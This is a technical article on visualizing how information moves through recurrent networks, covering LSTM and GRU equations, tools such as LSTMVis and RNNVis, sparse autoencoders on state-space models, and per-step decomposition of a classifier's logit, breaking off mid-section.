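# Visualizing how information moves through a recurrent network to its final prediction

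## What does a recurrent network pass from one time step to the next?

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as text, speech, handwriting or a series of measurements, one element at a time. At each time step, it combines the new element with the hidden state, a vector of numbers from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state, which it passes to the next step. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can process sequences of any length. According to *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012), researchers proposed the design in the 1980s for modelling time series. Visualizing such a network means drawing what the hidden state holds, how it changes over the sequence, and which parts of the input affect the prediction.

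For some years, transformers, which compare every position in a text directly with other positions, displaced recurrent networks in most language work. Recurrence has since returned in two forms. State-space models such as Mamba replace those pairwise comparisons with a compressed recurrent state, as *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites released language models built on them, including Codestral Mamba and Nemotron-H. Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times, so they recur over depth instead of over the sequence. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) places them within a line of work that moves reasoning from written tokens into internal states. Interpretability work on looped transformers includes *Inside the Loop* (2026),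 a mechanistic study on a permutation task.

### The update and the readout

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at time step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights. The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. A constant bias vector is usually added to the sum, but it doesn't affect anything below. The starting state $h_0$ is usually zero. With 512 units, $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, so the new value of each unit can depend on the old value of every unit.

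Text must be converted to vectors before the network can process it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks on the text of *War and Peace*, which uses 87 distinct characters. They represented each character as a vector of 87 numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $U$ by such a vector selects one column of $U$. The letter "e" therefore adds the same column to the sum wherever it occurs, and all information about earlier characters comes from the other term, $W h_{t-1}$.

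A readout turns the hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies $h_t$ by another weight matrix to give each possible class a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Because the readout has no access to earlier inputs, the input at step 1 can affect the prediction at step 100 only if every hidden state in between carries some information about it.

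### The network as a grid

Most practical networks stack several recurrent layers. At each time step, layer 2 takes the hidden state of layer 1 as its input, layer 3 takes that of layer 2, and the readout takes that of the top layer. Karpathy and colleagues draw this as a grid, with time steps running across, layers running up, and the inputs in the bottom row. Each cell above the inputs receives one arrow from the layer below at the same time step and one from the same layer at the previous step. Practitioners call this drawing the unrolled network, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* describes it as a feedforward network whose layers share their parameters across time steps. Each recurrent layer has its own weights, which it uses at every time step.

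In the grid of a three-layer network unrolled for 100 steps, information from the first input can move up a layer at any step, so there are 5,050 possible paths from that input to the last readout. The information may travel along a few of these paths or spread over nearly all of them.

Tasks differ in when the readout makes a prediction. A network that labels a filmed action as jumping or dancing reads the whole clip and predicts once, a layout that Schiele and Fritz, in *High Level Computer Vision*, call many-to-one. The encoder in the translation model of Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, is similar. It reads a phrase up to an end marker, and its last hidden state, 1,000 numbers, represents the whole phrase. A language model instead predicts at every step. After each character,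 Karpathy's networks output a probability for every possible next character.

This difference affects how to interpret any picture of the states. In a network that predicts only at the end, a state halfway through the sequence can influence the prediction only through later states. In a language model, the same state also feeds a prediction of its own, so an active unit may be helping to choose the next character, storing information for use two hundred characters later, or both. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction for training between the error that reaches a hidden state through its own readout and the error that comes back through later states.

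### Gated memory: the LSTM and the GRU

Much of the work on visualizing recurrent networks studies the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It passes two vectors forward: the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. In its common form, again without biases, it computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t) && \text{forget gate}\\
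i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{new cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{new hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate scales the previous cell state. Despite its name, it keeps everything at a value of 1 and erases everything at 0. The input gate sets how much of the candidate the network adds to the cell state. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, without changing the cell state itself.

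Suppose a unit has a cell state of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −1. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. With the output gate at 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.7), or about 0.47. With the output gate at 0, the hidden state would be 0, but the cell state would still be 1.7 and available to later steps. A plot of hidden states alone would miss that stored value. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found cell states easier to work with in *LSTMVis*, a tool for browsing the states of such networks that could display either vector. Capturing everything passed from one time step to the next requires both vectors from every layer, which is 3,072 numbers for an LSTM with three layers of 512 units each.

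According to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the first version of the LSTM had only input and output gates, and the forget gate was added later so that the network could reset its own memory. To test how much each part matters, they compared a standard LSTM with eight variants, each changed in one respect, in 5,400 training experiments on speech, handwriting and music. The forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state proved the most critical parts. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) kept only the forget gate and got better results than with all three gates on the five tasks it tried. These experiments rank the parts by how well a network performs when trained without them, but performance scores cannot show what a gate lets through on a given sentence.

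The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced as a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate cell state. An update gate $z_t$ blends the old hidden state with a candidate $\tilde h_t$. In Karpathy's notation, the new hidden state is $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$, while Cho's equations swap the two weights. A reset gate scales the old hidden state used to compute the candidate. When the reset gate is 0, the candidate depends only on the current input.

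Gating improves a recurrent network's predictions. Karpathy and colleagues compared LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with nearly equal numbers of parameters. On *War and Peace*, three-layer networks in their second-largest size class reached a test loss of 1.141 for the LSTM, 1.138 for the GRU and 1.239 for the plain network, where lower is better. This is one reason the plain update appears more often in textbooks than in visualization experiments.

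### One factor per step

Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation through time, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward across the unrolled grid. Several visualization methods borrow one piece of it. For a single layer, the effect of a tiny change in the hidden state at step $k$ on the hidden state at the last step $T$ is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial h_{T-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

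The product has one factor for each step between the two states. Each factor is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that lists how every unit of one state responds to a tiny change in every unit of the state before it. For the plain tanh network, the factor at step $i$ is $W$ with each row scaled by one minus the square of the corresponding unit's value in $h_i$, so it changes with the input even though $W$ does not. Pascanu and colleagues use this product to explain why the influence of distant steps on training can shrink towards zero, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. The algorithm runs backward, but the same Jacobians also govern how a small disturbance of the state spreads through later steps, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

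### A network small enough to work by hand

Real hidden states have hundreds of units, and nobody can check a picture of them by eye. A network with one unit makes the arithmetic visible. Let

$$h_t = 0.5\, h_{t-1} + x_t$$

with starting state $h_0 = 0$, inputs 4, 0, 0, 1, and a readout that simply copies the last state, so the prediction is $y = h_4$. At each step the network halves what it had and adds what it reads.

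| Time step | Input | Half of the previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The prediction is 1.5. Leaving out tanh keeps every quantity in the example exact and gives the network the form of a basic state-space layer. *MambAdapter* (2026) writes that layer's update as a matrix times the previous state plus a matrix times the input.

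### Four meanings of "information flow"

Saying that information flows from an input to a prediction can mean at least four things, and each meaning leads to a different answer for the small network.

They may mean what a state *contains*, which is what an observer could work out about the inputs from the state alone. The question behind Strobelt and colleagues' tool is "What information does an RNN capture in its hidden feature-states?" In the example, $h_3$ is 1. The inputs 4, 0, 0 lead to that state, but so do 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 1. The state determines the weighted sum of the three inputs but not which of them contributed to it. An observer who knew that only the first input is ever nonzero could still recover the 4. What a state contains therefore depends on which input sequences are considered possible, and this also applies to any probe, a separate model trained to predict some property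 of the input from the hidden state.

A second meaning is *sensitivity*, or how the prediction would change if an input changed. If the second input rises from 0 to 1, the states become 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction rises by 0.25, which is the product of two factors of 0.5, one for each step from $h_2$ to $h_4$. So the prediction depends on the second input. In a network with tanh, the measured sensitivity depends on the size of the change, and methods of this kind use the gradient, which measures sensitivity to a vanishingly small change.

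But the second input was 0, so it added nothing to the network's output of 1.5. Its *contribution*, meaning the share of the prediction that came from it, is therefore zero. A heatmap of sensitivity colours that input, while a heatmap of contribution leaves it blank. Both are correct, but readers can't tell which one they are looking at if the caption says only "importance".

The remaining meaning concerns what changes when someone alters a state while the network is running, which is called an *intervention*. If we set $h_2$ to 0 instead of 2 and let the network continue, $h_3$ becomes 0, $h_4$ becomes 1, and the prediction drops by a third, so this network was using $h_2$. But a state can also hold information that the network never uses. For example, we could add a second unit that stores the first input, 4, unchanged to the end, with no connections to other units and a weight of 0 in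 the readout. A probe would find the 4 in the hidden state, but overwriting that unit would leave the prediction at 1.5.

A diagram of connections shows which routes exist, but it doesn't answer any of these questions. The arrows show that an input can reach the states at its own step and later steps, but not earlier ones. In the unrolled drawing of the four-step network, the arrow from the second input looks just like the arrow from the first. If the weight 0.5 were changed to 0, nothing would cross from one step to the next, yet the drawing would stay the same. It is also the same before and after training.

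A trained network can make little use of the connections that carry its hidden state between time steps. Karpathy and colleagues recorded the gate values of a three-layer GRU as it read test text. In the first layer, the reset gates almost never rose above 0.9 and the update gates rarely fell below 0.1. The researchers took this as a sign that the layer barely uses its previous hidden state and works much like a feedforward layer. This interpretation is uncertain, because an update gate at 0.5 still carries half of the old state forward. Testing whether the prediction needs that state would require changing it and measuring the effect.

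## What does each hidden unit respond to as the sequence is read?

The simplest way to visualize a hidden unit is to colour each character of a text by the unit's value at that time step. Karpathy and colleagues did this for their best character-level LSTMs, using a scale from red, where the tanh of a unit's cell state was −1, to blue, where it was +1. They trained one network on *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of English prose with little markup, and another on 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, which is far more rigidly structured.

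Some units followed easily recognizable patterns. One unit's value started high on each new line and fell with every character until the next line break, so it worked as a counter of line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the code, units switched on inside comments and strings or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one responded more strongly as the indentation deepened. The networks were trained only to predict the next character, without labels for any of these patterns.

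The quote unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though Karpathy and colleagues unrolled the network for only 100 time steps during training. The gradient from an error at a closing quotation mark could not reach an opening mark more than 100 characters earlier. The researchers suggest that the unit first learned from short quotations and then generalized. That is plausible, because a rule such as "hold this value until a quotation mark appears" has no built-in length limit.

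The networks' predictions also suggest long memory. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a model limited to the previous 20 characters. The LSTM gave a higher probability to the correct character when it was a special character that depends on distant text. Some part of the state must therefore carry information over more than 20 steps, but the comparison doesn't identify which units do so.

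### How long a gate stays open

To see how long units could hold a value, the same researchers recorded every gate while the network read test text. They called a gate left-saturated when it was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They drew each gate as a circle, positioned by the fractions of time it was left-saturated and right-saturated. A forget gate in the bottom right corner of the plot is almost always above 0.9, so its unit keeps most of its cell state from one step to the next.

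Several forget gates stayed almost fully open nearly all the time, and the researchers described their units as "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate stayed below 0.1 all the time, so no unit worked purely from the current input. No output gate was permanently open or shut. In the upper layers, many gates switched between nearly open and nearly closed, while those in the first layer mostly took middling values. The researchers found this difference in all their models and could not explain it.

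The 0.9 threshold is too coarse to measure long memory. If a forget gate stays at 0.91 and nothing new arrives, only 0.008% of the original value remains after 100 characters. Keeping half of a value for 230 characters requires a forget gate of about 0.997. Both gate values count as right-saturated in the saturation plot. A unit can also hold its value with a lower forget gate by rewriting the value through its input gate at every step.

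### LSTMVis: from a passage to its units

Coloured text shows one unit at a time. The usual way to show all of them is a heat map, with a row for each unit, a column for each time step and colour for the value. Strobelt and colleagues tried this in an early prototype of LSTMVis and abandoned it. Heat maps became unwieldy with many units, and readers judge a value less accurately from its colour than from its position. The order of the rows is also arbitrary, so a band of similar rows can look like structure when it only reflects how the units are numbered.

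LSTMVis instead draws each unit as a line that rises and falls over the words. Several hundred lines on top of one another are unreadable, so the user filters them:

1. The user selects a span of text that might have some property in common with other passages. One example in the paper is "a little prince".
2. The user sets a threshold. The tool keeps the units whose value is at or above the threshold at every word of the span, and treats them as "on". Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units.
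3. The user can also require the units to be off just before or just after the span, which removes units that are on most of the time.
4. The tool searches the whole data set for other spans, of any length, where the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches.
5. The user colours the matching words by an annotation, such as part of speech, to see what the matches have in common.

For the search in step 4, let $S_1$ be the units selected by the user and $\ell$ the threshold. For a candidate span from time step $a$ to time step $b$, the tool collects

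$$S_2 = \{\, c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at time step $t$. It ranks candidates by the number of units that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and breaks ties in favour of spans with fewer extra units. Suppose the selection contains units 3, 8 and 21. A span with all three on ranks above a span with only 3 and 8 on, and it also ranks above one where unit 40 is on as well. This definition overlooks units that represent a property by a strongly negative value. A unit that sits at −0.9 throughout every quotation counts as off.

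Strobelt and colleagues tried the method on an artificial language of nested parentheses, up to four levels deep, in which each digit gives the current depth. They trained an LSTM on this language, using two layers of 300 units. When they selected the start of a fourth-level passage, several units were on, and the method returned other fourth-level passages of varying length. Because they had written the language, they could check these matches against the true depth.

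The results for English were less clear-cut. The researchers trained a two-layer LSTM with 650 units on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. Selecting a noun phrase returned almost entirely noun phrases, and selecting the beginning of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. But they wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" that the network distinguishes the two, so they tested this outside the tool. They computed the set of on units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection and projected the sets onto a plane, where the two types largely separated. The information that separated them was in the pattern over many units. The researchers rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning in text, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas.

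By contrast, in another LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied.

### RNNVis: from a word to the units it changes

In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) present RNNVis, a tool that measures how much each hidden unit changes when the network reads a single word, rather than a passage. They call this change, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, the network's response, and for an LSTM they use the change in the cell state. The changes add up to the final state, and some methods use this sum to split the final score into the change at each step.

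The same word can produce different changes in different contexts, so RNNVis averages over them. The expected response to a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta h_t \mid x_t = w\right]$$

and the tool estimates it as the mean change over every occurrence of $w$ in a text. The result is one number for each unit. To describe a unit, the tool lists the words with the largest expected responses, whether positive or negative.

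In the one-unit network from the previous section, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the response to an input also depends on the previous state. If the state is 1, an input of 1 raises it to 1.5, a response of +0.5. If the state is 4, the same input lowers it to 3, a response of −1. The average over these two contexts is −0.25, although the input added exactly 1 both times. Even an input of 0 produces a response of −2 when the state is 4, because the state decays by half at every step. The response combines this decay with what the input adds, and opposite responses can cancel in the average. RNNVis also plots the spread of the responses, which makes some of this visible.

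Ming and colleagues found that each word generally changes almost every unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to a set of words. They took this as evidence that the network spreads meaning over many units. But part of the result follows from the equations. Each input vector passes through a full matrix of weights, and the forget gates are always below 1, so hardly any unit keeps exactly the same value from one step to the next. The size and pattern of the changes are more informative. For example, in a two-layer LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" changed the last layer's units in similar ways, while "for" produced a very different pattern.

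RNNVis summarizes these many-to-many relations by treating words and units as two sets of points, joined by links whose weights are the expected responses. A co-clustering algorithm groups both sets at once, pairing each group of units with the group of words it responds to most. The tool draws the groups of units as "memory chips" and the groups of words as word clouds. In a small LSTM with 200 units per layer, one cloud held prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another held "would", "could" and "should". Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. The threshold in LSTMVis would pick up only the unit with the positive response.

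Ming and colleagues say that hidden units respond similarly to related words because of how the network updates its state, not only because the words have similar input vectors. Their pictures don't distinguish between these two explanations. A word enters the network only through its input vector, so two words with nearly identical vectors would change every unit in nearly the same way.

The expected response also doesn't show how a unit's response to a word depends on context, because it averages over all occurrences of the word. Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews and gave it two sentences that used "though" to join praise for the food with a complaint about the staff. One sentence began with the praise and the other with the complaint. At "though", the units that respond to negative words changed much more in the sentence that began with praise.

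### Numerical series with many features

Words are separate items, so a tool can average over all occurrences of "though", but a temperature reading rarely repeats exactly and arrives with hundreds of other measurements. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents MultiRNNExplorer, a tool for such data. The paper's networks forecast air pollution in Hong Kong from hourly readings of pollutants and weather. Each input feature is one kind of measurement at a given distance and direction from the target station, such as nitrogen dioxide 10 km to the east.

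To test whether a unit responds to a feature, the tool splits all time steps by the feature's value into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. It then compares the unit's values in each group with its values over all time steps, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if a unit is below zero in half of all hours but in only a fifth of the hours with the most fine-particle pollution, the gap at zero is 0.3, so the statistic is at least 0.3. The tool uses the largest of the three statistics as the strength of the relationship and sets gaps that are not statistically significant to zero. With 8,375 test cases, this filter removes little, because a gap of about 0.03 passes even when counting only one time step per case.

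In one of the networks, unit 92 responded to fine particles but not to sulphur dioxide, and unit 93 did the reverse. The tool groups units that relate similarly to the features, and features that relate similarly to the units. Shen and colleagues tried the kind of co-clustering that RNNVis uses but found that it gave poorer clusters on their data, because it forces each group of units to pair with one group of features. Some of the tidy pairing in RNNVis pictures may also come from this constraint in the algorithm.

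Shen and colleagues chose this comparison over changing one input at a time because changing inputs is slow and works poorly when features are correlated, but correlation is a problem for their method too. Fine and coarse particles usually rise and fall together, so a unit that depends only on coarse particles will also have different values in hours with many fine ones. The tool put the two kinds of particle in the same cluster, and the researchers interpreted this as something the network had learned, though the correlation in the weather data alone could produce the same cluster.

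### How researchers evaluated the tools

The evidence for these tools is mostly case studies, expert opinions and usage logs. Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online and recorded about 5,600 visitors in the first week and about 19,500 page views in 300 days. Only about 10% of users tried the demonstration, and most of those stayed with the data sets from the introductory video. The tool did help some researchers find faults. For example, a genomics researcher noticed that one layer of his network used very few of its available states, and that another had artefacts from a misaligned layer.

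Two experts who co-wrote the RNNVis paper carried out its main case studies. One of them noticed that the word clouds for the review classifier lacked obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst". The training data turned out to have three positive reviews for every negative one, which a count of the labels would also have shown. After the data was rebalanced and the classifier retrained, accuracy on the test set rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared in the clouds.

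Ming and colleagues then interviewed four other experts, who used the tool to compare the classifiers from before and after the fix. All four correctly guessed which performed better. That would happen by chance one time in sixteen. One expert had at first mistaken the memory chips for layers of the network.

Shen and colleagues relied on three case studies, which they discussed with air-quality researchers. Wind speed ranked high in the forecasts, and the researchers explained that wind carries pollution to Hong Kong from mainland China. Sulphur dioxide became important late in training, which the researchers explained by saying that it reacts in the air to form particles and that it comes from industry that also pollutes in other ways. Such agreement is weak evidence that a picture describes the network correctly, because experts who can explain a pattern after seeing it might have explained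 a different pattern just as well.

Those four guesses are the only conclusions the evaluators counted as correct or incorrect, and they were about which network performed better, not how either one worked. No evaluation compared users who had a tool with users who did not. A stricter test would need networks whose inner workings the experimenters already know, and some misleading pictures mixed in with the good ones. The test with the parenthesis language comes closest, but the developers were testing their own tool on a property they expected to find.

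### From "lights up inside quotes" to "stores quotation"

Even if a unit is blue throughout every quotation on a page, that page alone is not enough evidence to conclude that the unit stores whether the text is inside quotation marks.

Some units may seem meaningful only because they were selected from many. Karpathy and colleagues published several examples of units with clear patterns, and an LSTM with three layers of 512 units has 1,536 to choose from. If an irrelevant unit had one chance in 500 of matching the quotation marks in a short passage, about three units would match by accident. A fair test would choose the unit using one text, then count how often it is on inside and outside quotations in another. LSTMVis does part of this by listing other passages where the chosen units are on, but it doesn't list the quotations where they are off.

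Users can easily skip this test. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) used LSTMVis on a network that predicts the next event in a log of loan applications from a Dutch bank. They selected a declined application followed by the end of the case, and the best matches were mostly the same two events. They concluded that the unit "appears to represent" the ending of declined cases. They wrote that the matching process confirms such hypotheses, although Strobelt and colleagues had said that the tool could not confirm them. Finding similar passages shows that the unit is on for some declined cases, but not whether it stays off for other cases or whether the network uses it.

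A unit may also respond to something that usually accompanies quotation, such as conversational style. In a novel, most quoted text is speech, which uses "I" and "you" more than the narration around it. A unit that tracked conversational style would therefore be active in many of the same places as one that tracked quotation marks. To tell the two apart, a researcher can put quotation marks around a passage of narration and remove them from a conversation. The unit's activity should change with the marks only if it tracks them rather than style.

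Another problem arises when the network spreads one feature over several units. Suppose two units, A and B, keep track of quotation marks and parentheses. Being inside quotation marks adds 0.5 to both units' activations, while being inside parentheses adds 0.5 to A's and subtracts 0.5 from B's.

| Position in the text | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside quotation marks only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
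| Inside parentheses only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Inside both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On a page with quotations but no parentheses, both units look like perfect quote detectors. On a page with both, unit A is also active inside parentheses, and unit B shows no activation wherever a parenthesis falls inside a quotation. Neither unit alone encodes whether the text is inside a quotation, but their sum does so exactly. A reader who coloured the text by one unit at a time would miss this and might describe both units as noisy.

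Even a unit that passes all these checks may have no effect on the prediction. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, which fixes the unit at zero or at its average value while the network runs.

### Learned directions instead of units

In the table, quotation corresponds to the direction in the space of hidden states along which A and B rise together. Recent interpretability work looks for such directions instead of studying units one by one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) describes the two assumptions behind this approach: features are directions, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Under the second assumption, called superposition, the network gives features nearly perpendicular directions and activates only a few at a time. If superposition holds, many units must take part in several features,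 because there are more features than units.

The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network. It rebuilds each state vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and its training penalizes using many directions at once. Researchers can then colour a text by the weight of one direction, as Karpathy and colleagues coloured it by the value of one unit. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses this method because single neurons have multiple meanings. It turns 768-dimensional vectors from the state-space model Mamba-130m into 12,288 features. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also trains sparse autoencoders on Mamba's activations, as a first step towards changing the model's behaviour.

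The 768 dimensions in that comparison belong to the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to at a given position in the text. A feature found there describes what passes between layers rather than between time steps. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applied the idea to the recurrent memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model whose recurrent layers keep their memory in matrices. Each token updates a matrix by adding the outer product of two vectors, a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Young's autoencoder learns patterns of the same form, so one learned pattern can replace one token's update.

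This allowed Young to test the patterns directly. Wherever a pattern was active, he removed the model's own update, inserted the pattern at its learned strength and let the model continue. He then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from their original values. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, inserting the pattern disturbed the output less than deleting the update did. This is better evidence than coloured text because it involves the model's predictions, but deletion is a weak baseline. In layer 9, the median disturbance was 0.40 with the pattern and 1.09 with deletion. In layer 1, it was 2.07 with the pattern and 2.82 with deletion, a reduction of only about a quarter.

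For a few patterns, Young could also calculate how they would affect a later prediction. His formula multiplies the forget gates between the two time steps by how well the pattern matches what the later token reads from the memory and by how well it matches the output weights of the predicted word. For the eight patterns he checked, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes to the logits. The formula failed on Mamba-2, another recurrent design, and in a larger Qwen model the replacement test did no better than chance.

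The learned patterns can be as easy to name as Karpathy's units. One was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another on fragments of proper nouns that the text had just introduced. But when Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the patterns reappeared in nearly the same form. The proportions of different types of pattern were much more stable. A label such as "proper nouns" may therefore describe one training run of the autoencoder as much as the language model.

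## How does the prediction take shape before the last step?

The readout turns a hidden state into class probabilities, so it shows fairly directly which answer the network is heading towards. Knowing that a unit tracks quotation marks or line length doesn't reveal this. A many-to-one network uses the readout only at the end, but a researcher can apply it to every earlier state as well. For a 200-word film review, this intermediate readout gives 200 predictions, one after each word. Each is what the network would have predicted if the review had stopped there.

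Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks*, built a tool around this idea. They trained an LSTM with one layer of 100 units to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 85% accuracy. A similar LSTM sorted Reuters news articles into five topics with 93% accuracy. For reviews, the tool colours each word by the prediction after that word, from pink for negative through grey to blue for positive. Five topics don't fit on one colour scale, so for news articles the tool adds a heat map with a row for each topic and a column for each time step, where stronger colour means higher probability.

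Some texts produced steady predictions. The prediction for one review became clearly positive at "powerful" and stayed positive, while the prediction for another was negative from the start. For an article about company earnings, no topic stood out until step 15, and the prediction hardly changed after step 20. Garcia and colleagues concluded that the words between those steps contained enough information for the classification. The heat map supports the slightly weaker claim that those words were enough for a network that had already read the first 15.

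Other predictions changed more often, such as one for a favourable review full of negative words, which switched between the two classes and settled on positive only near the end. The tool also helps explain errors. The prediction for one negative review was mostly negative through the first half, but then the reviewer named an actor and praised a different film. The review ended with "academy award winner", and the network labelled it positive.

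In another negative review, which the network classified correctly, the prediction jumped to strongly positive at the actress Kristy Swanson's name. Garcia and colleagues call this an undesired bias. A single jump is weak evidence of bias, because the same name might have a different effect after other words. Replacing her name with other names in the same sentence would be a better test.

### A map of the states behind the predictions

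The tool also draws every hidden state as a point on a two-dimensional map, using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar states close together. It colours each point by its intermediate readout and joins the points for each text with a line. For film reviews, the points formed a band from negative to positive. The lines for typical reviews began in the neutral part and soon jumped towards one end.

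With five topics, the map hides uncertainty because each point shows only its most probable topic. For one article on foreign exchange, the heat map showed nearly equal probabilities for all five topics throughout. On the map, however, the article's states all lay among others with the same predicted topic, which made the prediction look certain from the start. The lengths of the lines can also mislead. Garcia and colleagues point out a line that looks like a large jump, but a bar chart of the true distances shows a larger change at another step.

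### Splitting the final logit into steps

The intermediate readouts also give an exact account of how the final score built up. Let $u$ be the readout weights for one class, so that the logit at time step $t$ is $u \cdot h_t$. Since $h_0 = 0$, the final logit equals the sum of the changes along the way:

$$u \cdot h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Every state except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the readout has a bias, the running logit starts from the bias instead of zero. The equation holds exactly for any recurrent network with a linear readout.

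In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the readout copies the state, so $u = 1$. The table compares the change at each step with how much of that step's input remains in the final state.

| Time step | Input | State | Change in the running prediction | Part of the final 1.5 that came from this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | +4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
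| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

The last two columns both add up to 1.5, but they measure different things. As with the responses in RNNVis, each change combines what the input adds with the decay of the old state, so steps 2 and 3 score below zero and the last step scores only +0.5. The split shows when the running answer changed, but not which input supplied it. In a film review, an unimportant word such as "the" can get a negative score just because the state left by earlier words decays as the network reads it.

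Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, introduced a version of this split for the LSTM. Instead of the change in the hidden state, they used

$$u \cdot \big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\big)$$

where $o_T$ is the output gate at the last step. These terms also add up to the final logit, but they can assign the same change to a different step. Suppose a unit writes 2 into its cell state at step 3 and keeps it there, while its output gate stays at 0 until step 10 and then opens fully. In the hidden state, the whole change of tanh(2), about 0.96, happens at step 10. Murdoch and Szlam's version assigns it to step 3, when the network stored the value. The cost is that their running totals are no longer predictions the network would have made at the time, because they use an output gate from the end of the text.

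Their version still ignores what the forget gates do after a word, so a word can score highly even if the network later erases what it stored for that word. Murdoch and Szlam found many such false positives and made a second version that accounts for the later forget gates. To compare the methods, they used high-scoring phrases as simple rules for answering questions about films. The original LSTM answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. Rules based on the per-step changes reached 69.4%, those with the forget-gate correction 74.3%, and those based on gradients 57.4%. The per-step changes are therefore a fairly good guide to which phrases matter, even though they are not contributions. A later section covers methods designed to measure contributions, such as the contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018).

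A class's logit can also rise without its probability rising. If the logits of all classes rise by 2, softmax gives the same probabilities as before. To see when a network came to favour one class over another, a researcher should decompose the difference between their logits, using $u_a - u_b$ in place of $u$.

### When the readout misreads an earlier state

The main objection to intermediate readouts is that a many-to-one network learns its readout only from final states. Earlier states may hold the same information in a form that this readout can't decode.

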